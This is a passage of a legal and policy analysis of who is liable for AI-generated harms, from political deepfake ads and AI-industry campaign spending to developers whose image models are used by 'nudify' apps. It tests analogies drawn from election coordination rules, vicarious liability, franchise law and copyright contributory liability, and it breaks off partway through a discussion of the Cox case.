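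Political ads can often legally omit a label disclosing their use of AI. Federal law doesn't require one, and Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, cites a count of about 31 states that regulate political deepfakes, at least 28 of which require disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing labels to this patchwork of laws.

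### Who answered for the ads

In Washington State, a political action committee called WA Wins mailed voters a picture of Michael Shepard, a Democratic candidate for the state Senate, holding a lit match to someone's back pocket while money spilled out. The committee has ties to the state Senate's Republicans, and Shepard's Republican opponent, Erika Creydt, stood to gain from the mailer. According to Santos (2026), in *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law*, the Senate Democrats' campaign organisation sent WA Wins a cease-and-desist letter on 8 October, alleging that the committee had put an ordinary photograph of Shepard into a fabricated scene without saying so.

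State law allows a candidate to seek damages or an injunction over such an image. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it realistically showed something that never happened and left a fundamentally different impression from the original. An advertiser that clearly disclosed the manipulation has a defence. Chris Gildon, the Republican senator listed as the committee's officer, replied that nobody believes Shepard is "literally lighting people's pants on fire". His reply is a strong one if the law covers only realistic fakes.

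The Democrats directed their demands at WA Wins, the mailer's publisher. Santos reports no demands on Creydt or the maker of the image software. WA Wins has ties to senators in Creydt's party and could easily have discussed the mailer with her, but the complaint was about the missing label, which was the committee's responsibility whether or not they had talked.

In Texas, the publisher of an AI-generated campaign video may have had nothing to answer for. On 9 June, Citizens for Sanity announced that it was spending six figures on airtime for a video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" that praises gender transitions for minors. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) identifies Citizens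 for Sanity as a conservative nonprofit. The group posted six AI ads mocking Talarico over several days and did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

The Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, was the likely beneficiary. He spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), while outside groups on both sides paid for 82.5% of the more than $112 million of advertising in the race. Texas bans deepfakes meant to influence an election only in the last 30 days before it, so a video that ran in June and then stopped would not be covered, however much it helped Paxton.

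Scott Colom, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Mississippi, both published his ads and stood to benefit from them. On 23 October the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, warned him that AI ads on his campaign's social media accounts appeared to break the state's deepfake law, and that she might seek an injunction. Arrington (2026) reports in *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction* that Colom agreed to delete them because he did not want her to spend taxpayers' money on a lawsuit.

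Walker describes similar complaints against other politicians who published their own AI ads. After an opponent sent him a cease-and-desist letter, Representative Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

A candidate can also gain from AI videos without publishing or paying for them. Spencer Pratt became prominent in a California primary this year partly through widely shared AI videos, and FiftyPlusOne says fans made many of them. A law aimed at publishers gives nobody a claim against a candidate for videos that supporters make and publish independently.

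### What the state laws punish

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election, but only if the person sharing it knows it is a deepfake and intends to damage a candidate or influence the result. For the supporter's video, the outside group is the obvious defendant under such a law. The rival candidate is not liable unless her campaign knowingly passes the video on. The developer did not share the video and probably doesn't care who wins.

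In 2025, X challenged the Minnesota law, arguing that it is overridden by Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for their users' posts. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law, which requires intent to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she found no evidence that the company spread deepfakes to influence elections, and called it "agnostic about a user's motivation". The developer of a general-purpose video tool could describe itself the same way. A law with this intent requirement will therefore seldom reach a toolmaker, even one whose product does most of the work of making the deepfake.

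Provinzino's ruling did not decide X's separate claim that the law violates the First Amendment. Two other challengers, the state legislator Mary Franson and the parody video maker Christopher Kohls, had already failed to get the law blocked. Provinzino held that Kohls faced no threat from the law because he labelled his videos as parody, and that Franson, who had waited 16 months, had asked too late. A federal appeals court agreed about Franson in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state can enforce the law while the case continues. These rulings concern who may sue and when, so they don't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

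California's laws have done worse in court. One 2024 statute required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and another let people sue those who distributed it. Kohls and X were among the challengers. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down the first because it conflicted with Section 230 and the second because it violated the First Amendment. California separately requires disclaimers on AI-made campaign ads. Adam Silver, who chairs the state's campaign regulator, described the agency's work to apply that requirement in an interview with Greenwood (2026), *Q&A*.

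Disclaimer laws raise free-speech problems, as bans do, though they seem milder. Silver cited research by the American Association of Political Consultants that found an AI label changes how some voters receive the same message. Greenwood, who had seen the study, said the label reduced trust. Advertisers therefore have a reason to leave it off, and they can plausibly complain that the state is making their speech less persuasive. In September 2026 a judge found Montana's disclaimer law for negative political ads likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

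### AI companies' own political money

AI companies and their executives were also major donors in the midterms. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and traced the money through election filings. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation, raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It passed $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, aimed at Republicans. A Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", both without mentioning AI.

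Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety regulation. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, but the super PACs it funds must report what they receive. Their filings show that it gave $15.4 million to a group that backs Democrats, $7.9 million to one that backs Republicans, and $1 million to a bipartisan one. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Even if the nonprofit complies, the gift can free other donors' money for campaigns.

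The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

These sums show that the AI industry wants influence over AI law. They don't make a donor responsible for a deepfake, because paying for advocacy is a different act from supplying the tool that injured someone. WA Wins may have used software from a company that has made no political donations, and Think Big can hire a film crew instead of using AI. To hold a developer responsible for a particular fake, a victim would need to connect the developer to it, through its model or some other help.

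Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes a less clear-cut case. In April 2026 its writer, Tyler Johnston, investigated an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the AI industry, and found links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future. If the links are what they appear to be, the donors' money may have helped pay for a deceptive use of AI. OpenAI would be the toolmaker as well only if the site ran on one of its models.

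Outsiders have trouble checking such links. The Campaign Legal Center has complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which give mail centres as their addresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) puts the total at over $10 million by May. If the allegation is right, the public can't see who made the ads or whether the same firms also worked for the candidates, and so can't tell whether the common-vendor rule applies.

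### Translating the test

The federal coordination test could still be useful for AI, because it separates ordinary contact between two independent parties from joint work. In this analogy, which has no legal force, the developer replaces the candidate as the party that gains, and the deployer or user replaces the outside group. The payment prong becomes a requirement that someone other than the developer commits the harmful act. The content prong limits the test to harmful outputs of a defined kind, such as unlawful sexual images. The conduct prong translates as follows.

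| Election law | AI supply | Ordinary business that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Request or suggestion | The developer markets the model for the harmful use, or agrees when a customer proposes it | Advertising a general photo editor |
| Material involvement | Its engineers tune the model or loosen a filter for the harmful product | Repairing an outage |
| Substantial discussion | Its staff privately explain which requests get past the safeguards, and the customer builds on that | Publishing technical documentation |
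| Common vendor or former employee | Shared staff, or shared data, give the customer confidential knowledge of the safeguards | Renting servers from the same cloud company |
| Redbox | The developer signals in public that its safeguards are loose | Publishing honest safety test results |

The rule on vendors and former employees applies to AI developers with little change. Just as a candidate is not responsible for a former employee's leak, a developer would not be responsible on this ground for an engineer who quit and took the design of its filters to a "nudify" app. The developer might be responsible if it had lent the engineer to the app.

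An AI version of the test should not copy the FEC's treatment of redboxing. The FEC's view that a public post is not a request would excuse nearly all AI marketing, since companies usually advertise to everyone. One reason for the FEC's caution is also weaker here, because a candidate's web page is political speech, while US courts give commercial advertising less protection and give none to advertising for an illegal product. The AI test should therefore count public signals and judge them by what a customer would take them to mean. A promise to "undress anyone" invites abuse, but a promise of fewer refusals is ambiguous because novelists and security researchers also dislike refusals.

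### The test cases

In the licensed app case, the developer only sells access on standard terms, which is not a request for misuse. Under the test, this does not count as coordination, despite the 20,000 unlawful images a month.

That would change if the app's operator complained that the filter blocks too many pictures of undressed people, and an engineer at the developer loosened it for that one customer. This would be material involvement. Suppose the old setting would have stopped 12,000 of the 20,000 images, and the app would have produced the other 8,000 anyway. Because the election rule applies to each message separately, it suggests holding the developer responsible only for the 12,000 images where its help made a difference. But a victim would need the developer's logs to find out which group her picture belongs to.

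The case of the downloaded model is simpler because the developer and the stranger have never dealt with each other, and a public download page with ordinary instructions is like a candidate's published biography. The answer would change if the developer promoted the release as a way to make sexual images of real people. It is harder to classify a developer that only removed restrictions users disliked, as the plaintiffs in the Tennessee case say Stability AI did. Removing them may signal that abuse is welcome, or only that the old filter blocked too much harmless work.

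In the supporter's video, the toolmaker escapes liability unless it advertised its product for faking opponents. The rival candidate's legal position depends on her campaign's dealings with the group. In a federal race, the group's spending could count as a contribution to her if her aide suggested to the group that voters should hear about her opponent's corruption and the group paid to promote the video online. If the group posted the video without paying for promotion, the coordinated-communication rule would not apply, because an unpaid post is not a "public communication", regardless of how many people watch it.

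Under the rule, a truthful ad made after the same conversation would be an equally unlawful contribution. To blame the candidate for the deception, a court would also need to decide whether the aide's suggestion covered a fabricated confession or just an ordinary attack ad. The AI version of the test must likewise require that the developer's dealings with the customer concern the harmful use, since a good working relationship is not enough.

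### Objections to the analogy

The coordination rules exist to prevent corruption, but a girl whose photograph ends up in a "nudify" app is harmed just as much whether or not the app's owner ever spoke to the AI developer. The penalties differ too, since the FEC's fines go to the government and don't compensate anyone harmed by an ad.

This is a good reason not to make coordination a condition of all liability, but a weaker reason to ignore coordination where it exists. A developer that loosened a filter for an abusive app took part in the harm in a way an ordinary supplier did not, and that affects how much it is to blame, whether the law is protecting elections or people.

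The test also fails when the two sides don't need to talk. A candidate and a super PAC have to somehow agree on a message, but a developer can let an app company sign up and pay by credit card on an automated page, then supply it for years without a conversation. The licensed app case as first described is probably closer to normal business than the version with the helpful engineer, so a test that covers only the second version would miss most of the harm.

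Worse, developers could adapt to the test by learning less about their customers. A company that calls the maker of a suspicious app to ask about its users creates evidence of a discussion, which a competitor can avoid by never asking. Copying the firewall defence would add to the problem, because a barrier inside an AI company could keep reports of abuse from the staff who can cut off the customer.

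The test could partly fix this by exempting contacts made to investigate or prevent misuse. A company that asks questions would then be no worse off than a competitor that doesn't, but the competitor would still have no reason to start asking.

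## When one party controls another

Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe damages for an employee's wrong even if it never discussed that wrong with anyone. If a bakery's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the bakery has to pay the cyclist because of its relationship with the driver, even if it trained him well and told him to obey the signals. A similar rule for AI would close the gap in the coordination test, because a developer could not avoid liability by never talking to its customers. But a company that buys access to a model is normally a customer, and its relationship with the developer is very different from an employee's relationship with an employer.

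### The relationship and the wrong

English courts apply a two-stage test, which Lord Burrows summarised in the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). At the first stage, the claimant must show that the defendant employed the wrongdoer or had a relationship with him "akin to employment". Judges consider whether the wrongdoer was paid, how far the organisation controlled his work, how central the work was to its activities and whether he did it for the organisation's benefit. They also consider how the organisation appointed and removed people, and whether he had a place in its hierarchy. The court had earlier used this approach to hold the prison service liable for a prisoner who dropped a heavy bag of rice on a woman's back while working in a prison kitchen.

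The test does not cover someone who runs his own business. Between 1968 and about 1984, Barclays sent job applicants for medical examinations to Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor, and 126 of them later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank booked the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the bank was not vicariously liable. Bates had other patients and clients, earned a fee for each report, could turn work down, and no doubt carried his own insurance. Lady Hale accepted that the bank made the arrangements and chose the questions, but said that much the same is true of window cleaners and auditors.

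At the second stage, the claimant must show that the wrong was so closely connected to the work the organisation gave the wrongdoer that a court can fairly treat it as part of that work. In 2016 the supermarket chain Morrisons had to answer for a petrol station attendant who refused to print a customer's documents, followed him to his car and attacked him. In 2020 it did not have to answer for an auditor who put his colleagues' payroll data online, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company. In *BXB*, an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses raped a friend from his congregation at his home. The justices agreed that an elder's position was akin to employment, but found that he was not acting as an elder when he attacked her.

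American courts also distinguish employees from independent contractors, mainly by asking whether the hirer had the right to control how the person did the work. The Restatement (Second) of Agency, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, lists ten factors, six of which are especially useful for the licensed app case.

| Factor | What suggests employment | The licensed app |
|---|---|---|
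| Control over the details of the work | The hirer can tell the worker how to do the job | The developer can refuse requests but does not run the app |
| A distinct business | The worker has none | The app company has its own product and users |
| Tools and workplace | The hirer supplies them | The developer supplies the model and its servers |
| Payment | The hirer pays for the worker's time | The app company pays the developer |
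| The hirer's regular business | The work is part of it | Arguable, since the developer sells images through apps |
| The parties' own understanding | They think of it as employment | They think of it as a sale |

Payment shows the difference most clearly. An employer pays for work it wants done, but this developer has not asked the app company to do anything, and the app company pays the developer.

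The second step is also a problem for the victim. American courts usually require that the employee was doing the kind of work he was hired for and meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. But the app's user makes the unlawful image, and the user works for neither company. So even if a court treated the app company as the developer's employee, the victim would still have to show that the app company had itself committed a wrong, such as knowingly running a service for making such images.

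*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) rejects the argument that courts can leave out the app company and treat the model as the developer's employee because the model does the work and the developer controls it. The paper is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, on how existing law applies to AI harm that the defendant did not cause deliberately. Courts don't have to follow it, but are likely to consider it. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

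### Why employers pay

In 2012 Lord Phillips gave five reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Employers are more likely to have money and insurance, the employee acts on their behalf, the work is usually part of their business, they create the risk by assigning the work, and they have some control over the employee. The UK Supreme Court has since given little weight to the employer's wealth or control. Lord Burrows described the core idea as one of benefit and risk, where an organisation that benefits from the work of someone integrated into it should bear the cost of wrongs that person commits in that work. Academics call this enterprise risk. American writers often add deterrence, but the court has noted that it is absent from the English cases.

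Enterprise risk only partly fits a company that licenses a model. The developer earns money from every image and can expect some abuse. But it doesn't bring the app company into its organisation, and if enterprise risk didn't require that, it would have no obvious limit. The cloud company that rents servers to the app and the firm that processes its subscriptions also profit and could foresee abuse. The victim could reply that the model contributes far more to the harm than a rented server does. That's a fair point, but it concerns what the developer built and supplied, and it would be just as true if the developer had no control over its customers.

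A large developer can spread losses across many customers. If a court awarded $500 for each of the 20,000 unlawful images a month in the licensed app case, the total would be $10 million a month, 100 times what the app pays the developer. To recover that from this app alone, the developer would have to add $5 to the price of a 5-cent image, which would probably put the app out of business. If the developer sold a billion images a month across all its customers, one extra cent per image would be enough. A small developer couldn't do this. Loss spreading also can't by itself explain why the developer should pay, since an insurance company or the government could spread the loss at least as well.

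The developer can block a picture on its servers before the user sees it, which is more control than many employers have over their workers' actions. The bakery, for example, can't make its driver stop at a red light. But the developer has no say in whom the app company hires or how it treats its users, so in that respect it has less control than the bakery, which can train, reassign or dismiss its driver.

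Deterrence is probably the best argument for extending vicarious liability to a developer that supplies its model through an API. A developer that had to pay for every unlawful image would have reason to adopt any precaution that cost less than the damages it prevented. Courts wouldn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is useful when the developer knows much more than outsiders about what its filters can do. But liability could also lead the developer to refuse all requests for pictures of real people, or to drop small customers because checking them costs more than they pay. With the downloaded model, the developer could act only before release.

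### Responsibility for an independent contractor

A party that hires an independent contractor can sometimes be liable even though it does not control the contractor as an employer would.

One exception is apparent authority. American courts have often held a hospital liable for a self-employed emergency doctor's negligence if the hospital's conduct led patients to believe that he worked for it. An AI developer might face similar liability if it let another company present its app as the developer's own. But this would mainly help users who relied on the developer's name. A girl whose photograph someone else uploaded has usually never seen the app, so she could not have relied on anything in it.

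Someone who hires a contractor may also be liable for choosing carelessly. This is direct liability for the hirer's own negligence. It could apply by analogy to a developer that opened an account for an obvious "nudify" business without looking at its website.

Another exception covers unusually dangerous work. In a 1934 English case, a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash started a fire. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because it considered this kind of flash photography "extra-hazardous". Lord Sumption, in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), thought that many such decisions rested on arbitrary distinctions and might be ripe for re-examination. The exception would be hard to apply to general image generation, since 99% of the pictures in the licensed app case are lawful and the developer did not commission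 any of them.

*Woodland* itself was about a non-delegable duty, meaning a duty that a party can pay someone else to perform but remains responsible for. A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The education authority had hired an outside business to provide the lessons, and she alleged that its teacher and lifeguard had been careless. The justices let her claim against the authority go ahead. Lord Sumption set out five features of such cases, leaving aside those about hazards and highways:

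- The claimant is a child or a patient, or depends on the defendant's protection for some other reason.
- An existing relationship puts her in the defendant's care and gives it a positive duty to protect her.
- She has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
- The defendant hands part of the duty to a third party, along with the care of her that goes with it.
- The third party is careless in performing that very task.

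The authority's liability depended on its control over the child, whom her parents had to entrust to a school, and not on control over the pool or the teacher. Lord Sumption wanted to keep the duty narrow. A school that takes pupils to a museum, for example, does not become liable for the negligence of the museum's staff.

The taskforce applied this doctrine to hospitals. For example, an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, might buy a diagnostic AI tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool might harm a patient. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it took on. The Trust is liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes. It can try to recover the money from the developer,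 either under their contract or through the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) therefore advises hospitals to negotiate strong indemnities, promises to cover such losses. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn in *New tech, old law part 2* (2026) that a contract can also limit or prevent recovery.

The example is persuasive but less certain than it sounds. Under the fifth *Woodland* feature, somebody must have been careless, and a tool can miss a tumour even when its developer designed and tested it properly. A 1959 precedent also weighs against liability. The House of Lords held that an employer was not liable when a metal tool, carelessly made by a reputable manufacturer, injured a worker's eye. Parliament reversed that rule for employees in 1969, but not for patients. A court could distinguish the 1959 case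 by finding that a hospital that relies on AI to read scans has delegated part of the diagnosis rather than merely bought a tool.

The example is of limited use for the wider question, mainly because it makes the hospital, as deployer, pay for a failure further up the chain. The patient benefits because she can sue the hospital that treated her and leave it to pursue the developer. A stranger whose picture is processed by an image model has no such relationship with the developer, which never took her into its care.

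### What franchise courts count as control

Franchising is the closest business analogy to licensing a model. A company such as Domino's sells independent restaurant owners the right to use its brand and methods. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court majority observed that a franchisor can expand while "avoiding the risk and cost of running its own stores". The Tennessee plaintiffs allege a similar motive when they accuse xAI of trying to outsource liability.

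Franchisors often regulate recipes, uniforms, equipment and opening hours in great detail. American courts have mostly looked for something more specific before finding control. If such rules were enough, nearly every franchisor would be vicariously liable for its franchisees.

In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), a prisoner on work release worked at a franchisee-run Arby's restaurant in Wisconsin. He left work without permission and shot his former girlfriend and her fiancé, killing the fiancé. The victims' side argued that the franchisee had supervised him carelessly and that Arby's was vicariously liable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's was not liable because, although it had a say in many things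 at the restaurant, the franchisee was responsible for supervising the staff.

The California court reached a similar result in *Patterson*, by four votes to three. An employee of a Domino's franchisee said that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. According to Cobey, Rosenthal and Lotito's *Who's in Control Here*, the majority held that Domino's could be liable only if it had kept or assumed a general right of control over matters such as "hiring, direction, supervision, discipline, discharge". Perkins Coie's *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* adds that a comprehensive operating system was not enough by itself. The majority started with the contract, which left employment matters to the franchisee, but also examined how the two sides behaved in practice. The evidence included testimony that a Domino's representative had told the franchisee to get rid of the supervisor. The majority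 did not think this showed a general right of control, but the dissenters thought a jury should decide what it meant.

A franchisor is more likely to be held liable when the harm comes from something it prescribes. In a 1997 Oregon case, a customer bit into a stone in a Big Mac from a franchised restaurant. The court of appeals let her claim against McDonald's go to a jury, partly because the company set precise methods for handling and preparing the food.

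An AI developer's usage policy resembles a franchisor's operating manual. A rule against sexual images of real people, for example, sets a standard for every customer without putting the developer in charge of anyone's business. Monitoring resembles a franchisor's inspections. The power to cut off an app resembles the power to end a franchise, and many ordinary suppliers can also cut off a customer who breaks the contract. Under the reasoning in *Patterson*, none of these would normally make the developer vicariously liable.

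The *Kerl* test is less favorable to a developer that runs its model on its own servers. If the harm came from how the app company advertised or treated complaints, the developer probably had no control over that activity. But if it came from generating the image, the developer carried out that step itself and could have refused. Its role then goes beyond that of McDonald's, which prescribed how to make the hamburger but did not cook it. A court might find it simpler to treat generating the image as the developer's own conduct and drop the comparison with employers.

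(Copyright law has a separate rule that it also calls vicarious liability, which combines control with profit and doesn't require anything like employment.)

### When supervision adds to exposure

A crude control test could discourage supervision, much as a coordination test could discourage developers from asking about their customers. A company that scans images and closes abusive accounts would look more like an employer than a competitor that never checks would, so its lawyers might tell it to stop checking.

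The taskforce's statement raises a version of this problem. Its drafters thought that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to reduce risks. A&O Shearman point to the obvious risk of perverse incentives, but note that the idea has some support in English law. In a 2023 case about stolen cryptocurrency, the Court of Appeal found it arguable that software developers owed duties to the cryptocurrency's owners, because the developers exercised control by updating the code.

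The firm answers that withholding an update is risky too. If a court finds a duty anyway, the failure to update may breach it, and an unrepaired product is more likely to hurt someone who then sues. This should persuade a developer that already expects to owe a duty, but it is less persuasive for one that has a good chance of owing none. That developer might reasonably fear that its first safety update would be the evidence that convinces a judge it owes a duty.

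The franchise cases are a better reply because they separate general standards from daily management. Under US trademark law, brand owners can lose their trademark rights if they don't police the quality of what licensees sell. The judges in *Kerl* saw little sense in treating this supervision as proof of an employer's control. Courts could treat safety monitoring by AI developers the same way.

Courts can also count a right to control that the defendant doesn't use. Under that approach, a developer that could inspect images would gain nothing by choosing not to. It could still give up the right altogether by releasing the weights or by writing a contract that leaves all moderation to the customer. The contract may not work well, because a court can consider what the developer could actually do, whatever the contract says.

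Under the taskforce's approach to deliberate misuse, failing to supervise can itself count against the defendant, which avoids much of the difficulty. The taskforce concluded that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the defendant could have stopped the misuse and did not act when it should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage, along with the taskforce's view that liability for a more general-purpose system would require more extreme circumstances. The power to prevent harm isn't enough on its own, so a court still has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which is a question of negligence.

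The taskforce compared a general-purpose developer to a knife maker, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not usually liable for those crimes. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) calls this a somewhat extreme example. It is also a poor match for an API, because a knife maker has no contact with the knife after the sale, while a developer receives each new request and can refuse it. The comparison fits a downloaded model much better. The taskforce took a stricter view of harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. It thought the developer or deployer would very likely be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and that much would depend on how closely they supervised the system or should have supervised it.

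These arguments don't show how often fear of liability stops companies from supervising. Reputation, regulators and paying customers give developers other reasons to watch for abuse. But a rule that makes careful companies easier to sue than careless ones is hard to defend, even if it has little effect on how much they supervise.

### Mobley v. Workday

One American case has tested whether an AI vendor can be an agent. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that its tools ranked them, sometimes rejected them automatically, and disadvantaged older people, disabled people and some racial groups.

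Federal discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, and Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. But an employer's agent can itself count as an "employer" under these laws, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the plaintiffs argue that it was the employers' agent, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically.

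In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. On 22 June 2026 she granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss and denied the rest. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the claims under California's employment discrimination law survived because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from California. Their firm, Duane Morris, stresses that the decision was not a final ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools discriminated and that Workday was in fact an agent.

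A victim normally uses agency to reach the principal, as the cyclist does when he sues the bakery. In *Mobley*, the employers are the principals, and the applicants are using agency to sue the agent, Workday. The theory is that Workday did part of its customers' job itself, so the case is not a ruling that AI developers answer for what their customers do.

That theory could still matter a good deal to AI vendors, because a vendor resembles an agent more closely as its customer hands over more of a regulated decision. A bank that asked an AI company to approve or reject borrowers might create a similar relationship, if the relevant statute covered agents. The operator of an image app, by contrast, has not asked the developer to decide anything about the person in the photograph.

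### The test cases

In the licensed app case, the developer is not vicariously liable on the facts given. The app company runs its own business, and its users work for neither company. The developer's terms set a general standard, and its power to refuse an image does not put it in charge of the app.

The answer could change if the developer took over the relevant part of the business. Suppose it chose the app's editing templates, decided which photographs users could upload and gave the app's moderators daily instructions. Under the *Kerl* test, a court could hold it responsible for wrongs the app company committed in moderation. It would still not be responsible on this ground if, for example, the company stole users' card details, because the developer had no control over how the app handled payments. Without such a takeover, the fact that every image passes through the developer's servers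 is better evidence that the developer could have prevented the harm than that it employed anyone. That fact therefore belongs in a claim about the developer's own negligence.

In the case of the downloaded model, the victim has almost no claim against the developer based on control. The developer can forbid sexual images of real people in its licence, but a right to sue the stranger afterwards does not let it control how he uses the model. If control were the only ground of liability, developers could reduce their liability by giving up the power to intervene, and some might release weights for that reason.

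In the case of the supporter's video, the rival candidate is vicariously liable only if the outside group was in substance working for her campaign. Shared aims and a friendly phone call are not enough, although the call might count as coordination under election law. If her campaign manager assigned the group's staff their daily tasks and approved their work, they would start to look like campaign workers, even if someone else paid them. A court would then have to decide whether faking a confession was close enough to the work the campaign had given them. The connection would be clearer for a staff member told to produce attack videos than for one hired to knock on doors.

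The toolmaker doesn't control the group either. In England, though, it might face a separate claim, since a false confession can be defamatory. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the taskforce suggested a developer could count as a publisher of a defamatory statement, even if it only licensed its model, if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. That might apply if the tool also hosted the video and its maker could take it down, but not if the group had already downloaded the file and posted it elsewhere.

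## Knowing about a harm and intending it

If a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who has just told her he plans to burgle the house next door, most people would say she shares the blame, even though she has no control over him. Contributory liability likewise depends on a party's own culpable help or encouragement. An AI developer could therefore be liable for harm done by customers it doesn't control, depending on what it knew and what it wanted.

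Courts distinguish several states of mind, four of which matter most for suppliers:

- General awareness: the shopkeeper knows that burglars buy some of her crowbars, but not which ones.
- Particular knowledge: she knows that this buyer will use his crowbar for a burglary.
- Deliberate ignorance: she strongly suspects it and makes sure not to find out.
- Intent: she wants the burglary to succeed, perhaps because the buyer has promised her a share.

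A shopkeeper who knows that a particular customer plans to use a crowbar for a crime may still not intend the crime, because she may care only about the price of the crowbar. Much of the recent case law is about sellers like her.

### Copyright from the Betamax to Cox

American copyright law has unusually detailed rules on suppliers whose customers break the law, because copyright owners have repeatedly sued the makers of new copying technology. In the 1970s, film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Buyers could use it to record a television programme and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, but they could also use it to make illegal copies for sale. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court held that selling the machine to the public was not contributory infringement, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony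 must have known that some buyers would make illegal copies, but the justices found no precedent for holding a seller liable for that knowledge alone.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) was about free software that let people copy files from one another's computers. The software had lawful uses, although a statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The Court held that a jury could find the two companies behind the software liable for inducement, which means actively encouraging users to infringe. The companies had advertised to former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost its own copyright case. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising revenue grew with use. The Court added in a footnote that the failure to filter would not have been enough by itself.

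Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers, knew far more about individual customers than the previous supplier did. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Each gave the internet address of a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts and, after 13 notices, could end a subscriber's service. It did so only 32 times in that period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it.

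The record companies, this time including a part of Sony, won a $1 billion jury verdict for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the award and the finding of vicarious liability, which required a direct financial benefit from the infringement. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product to someone the supplier knows is using it to infringe was culpable enough.

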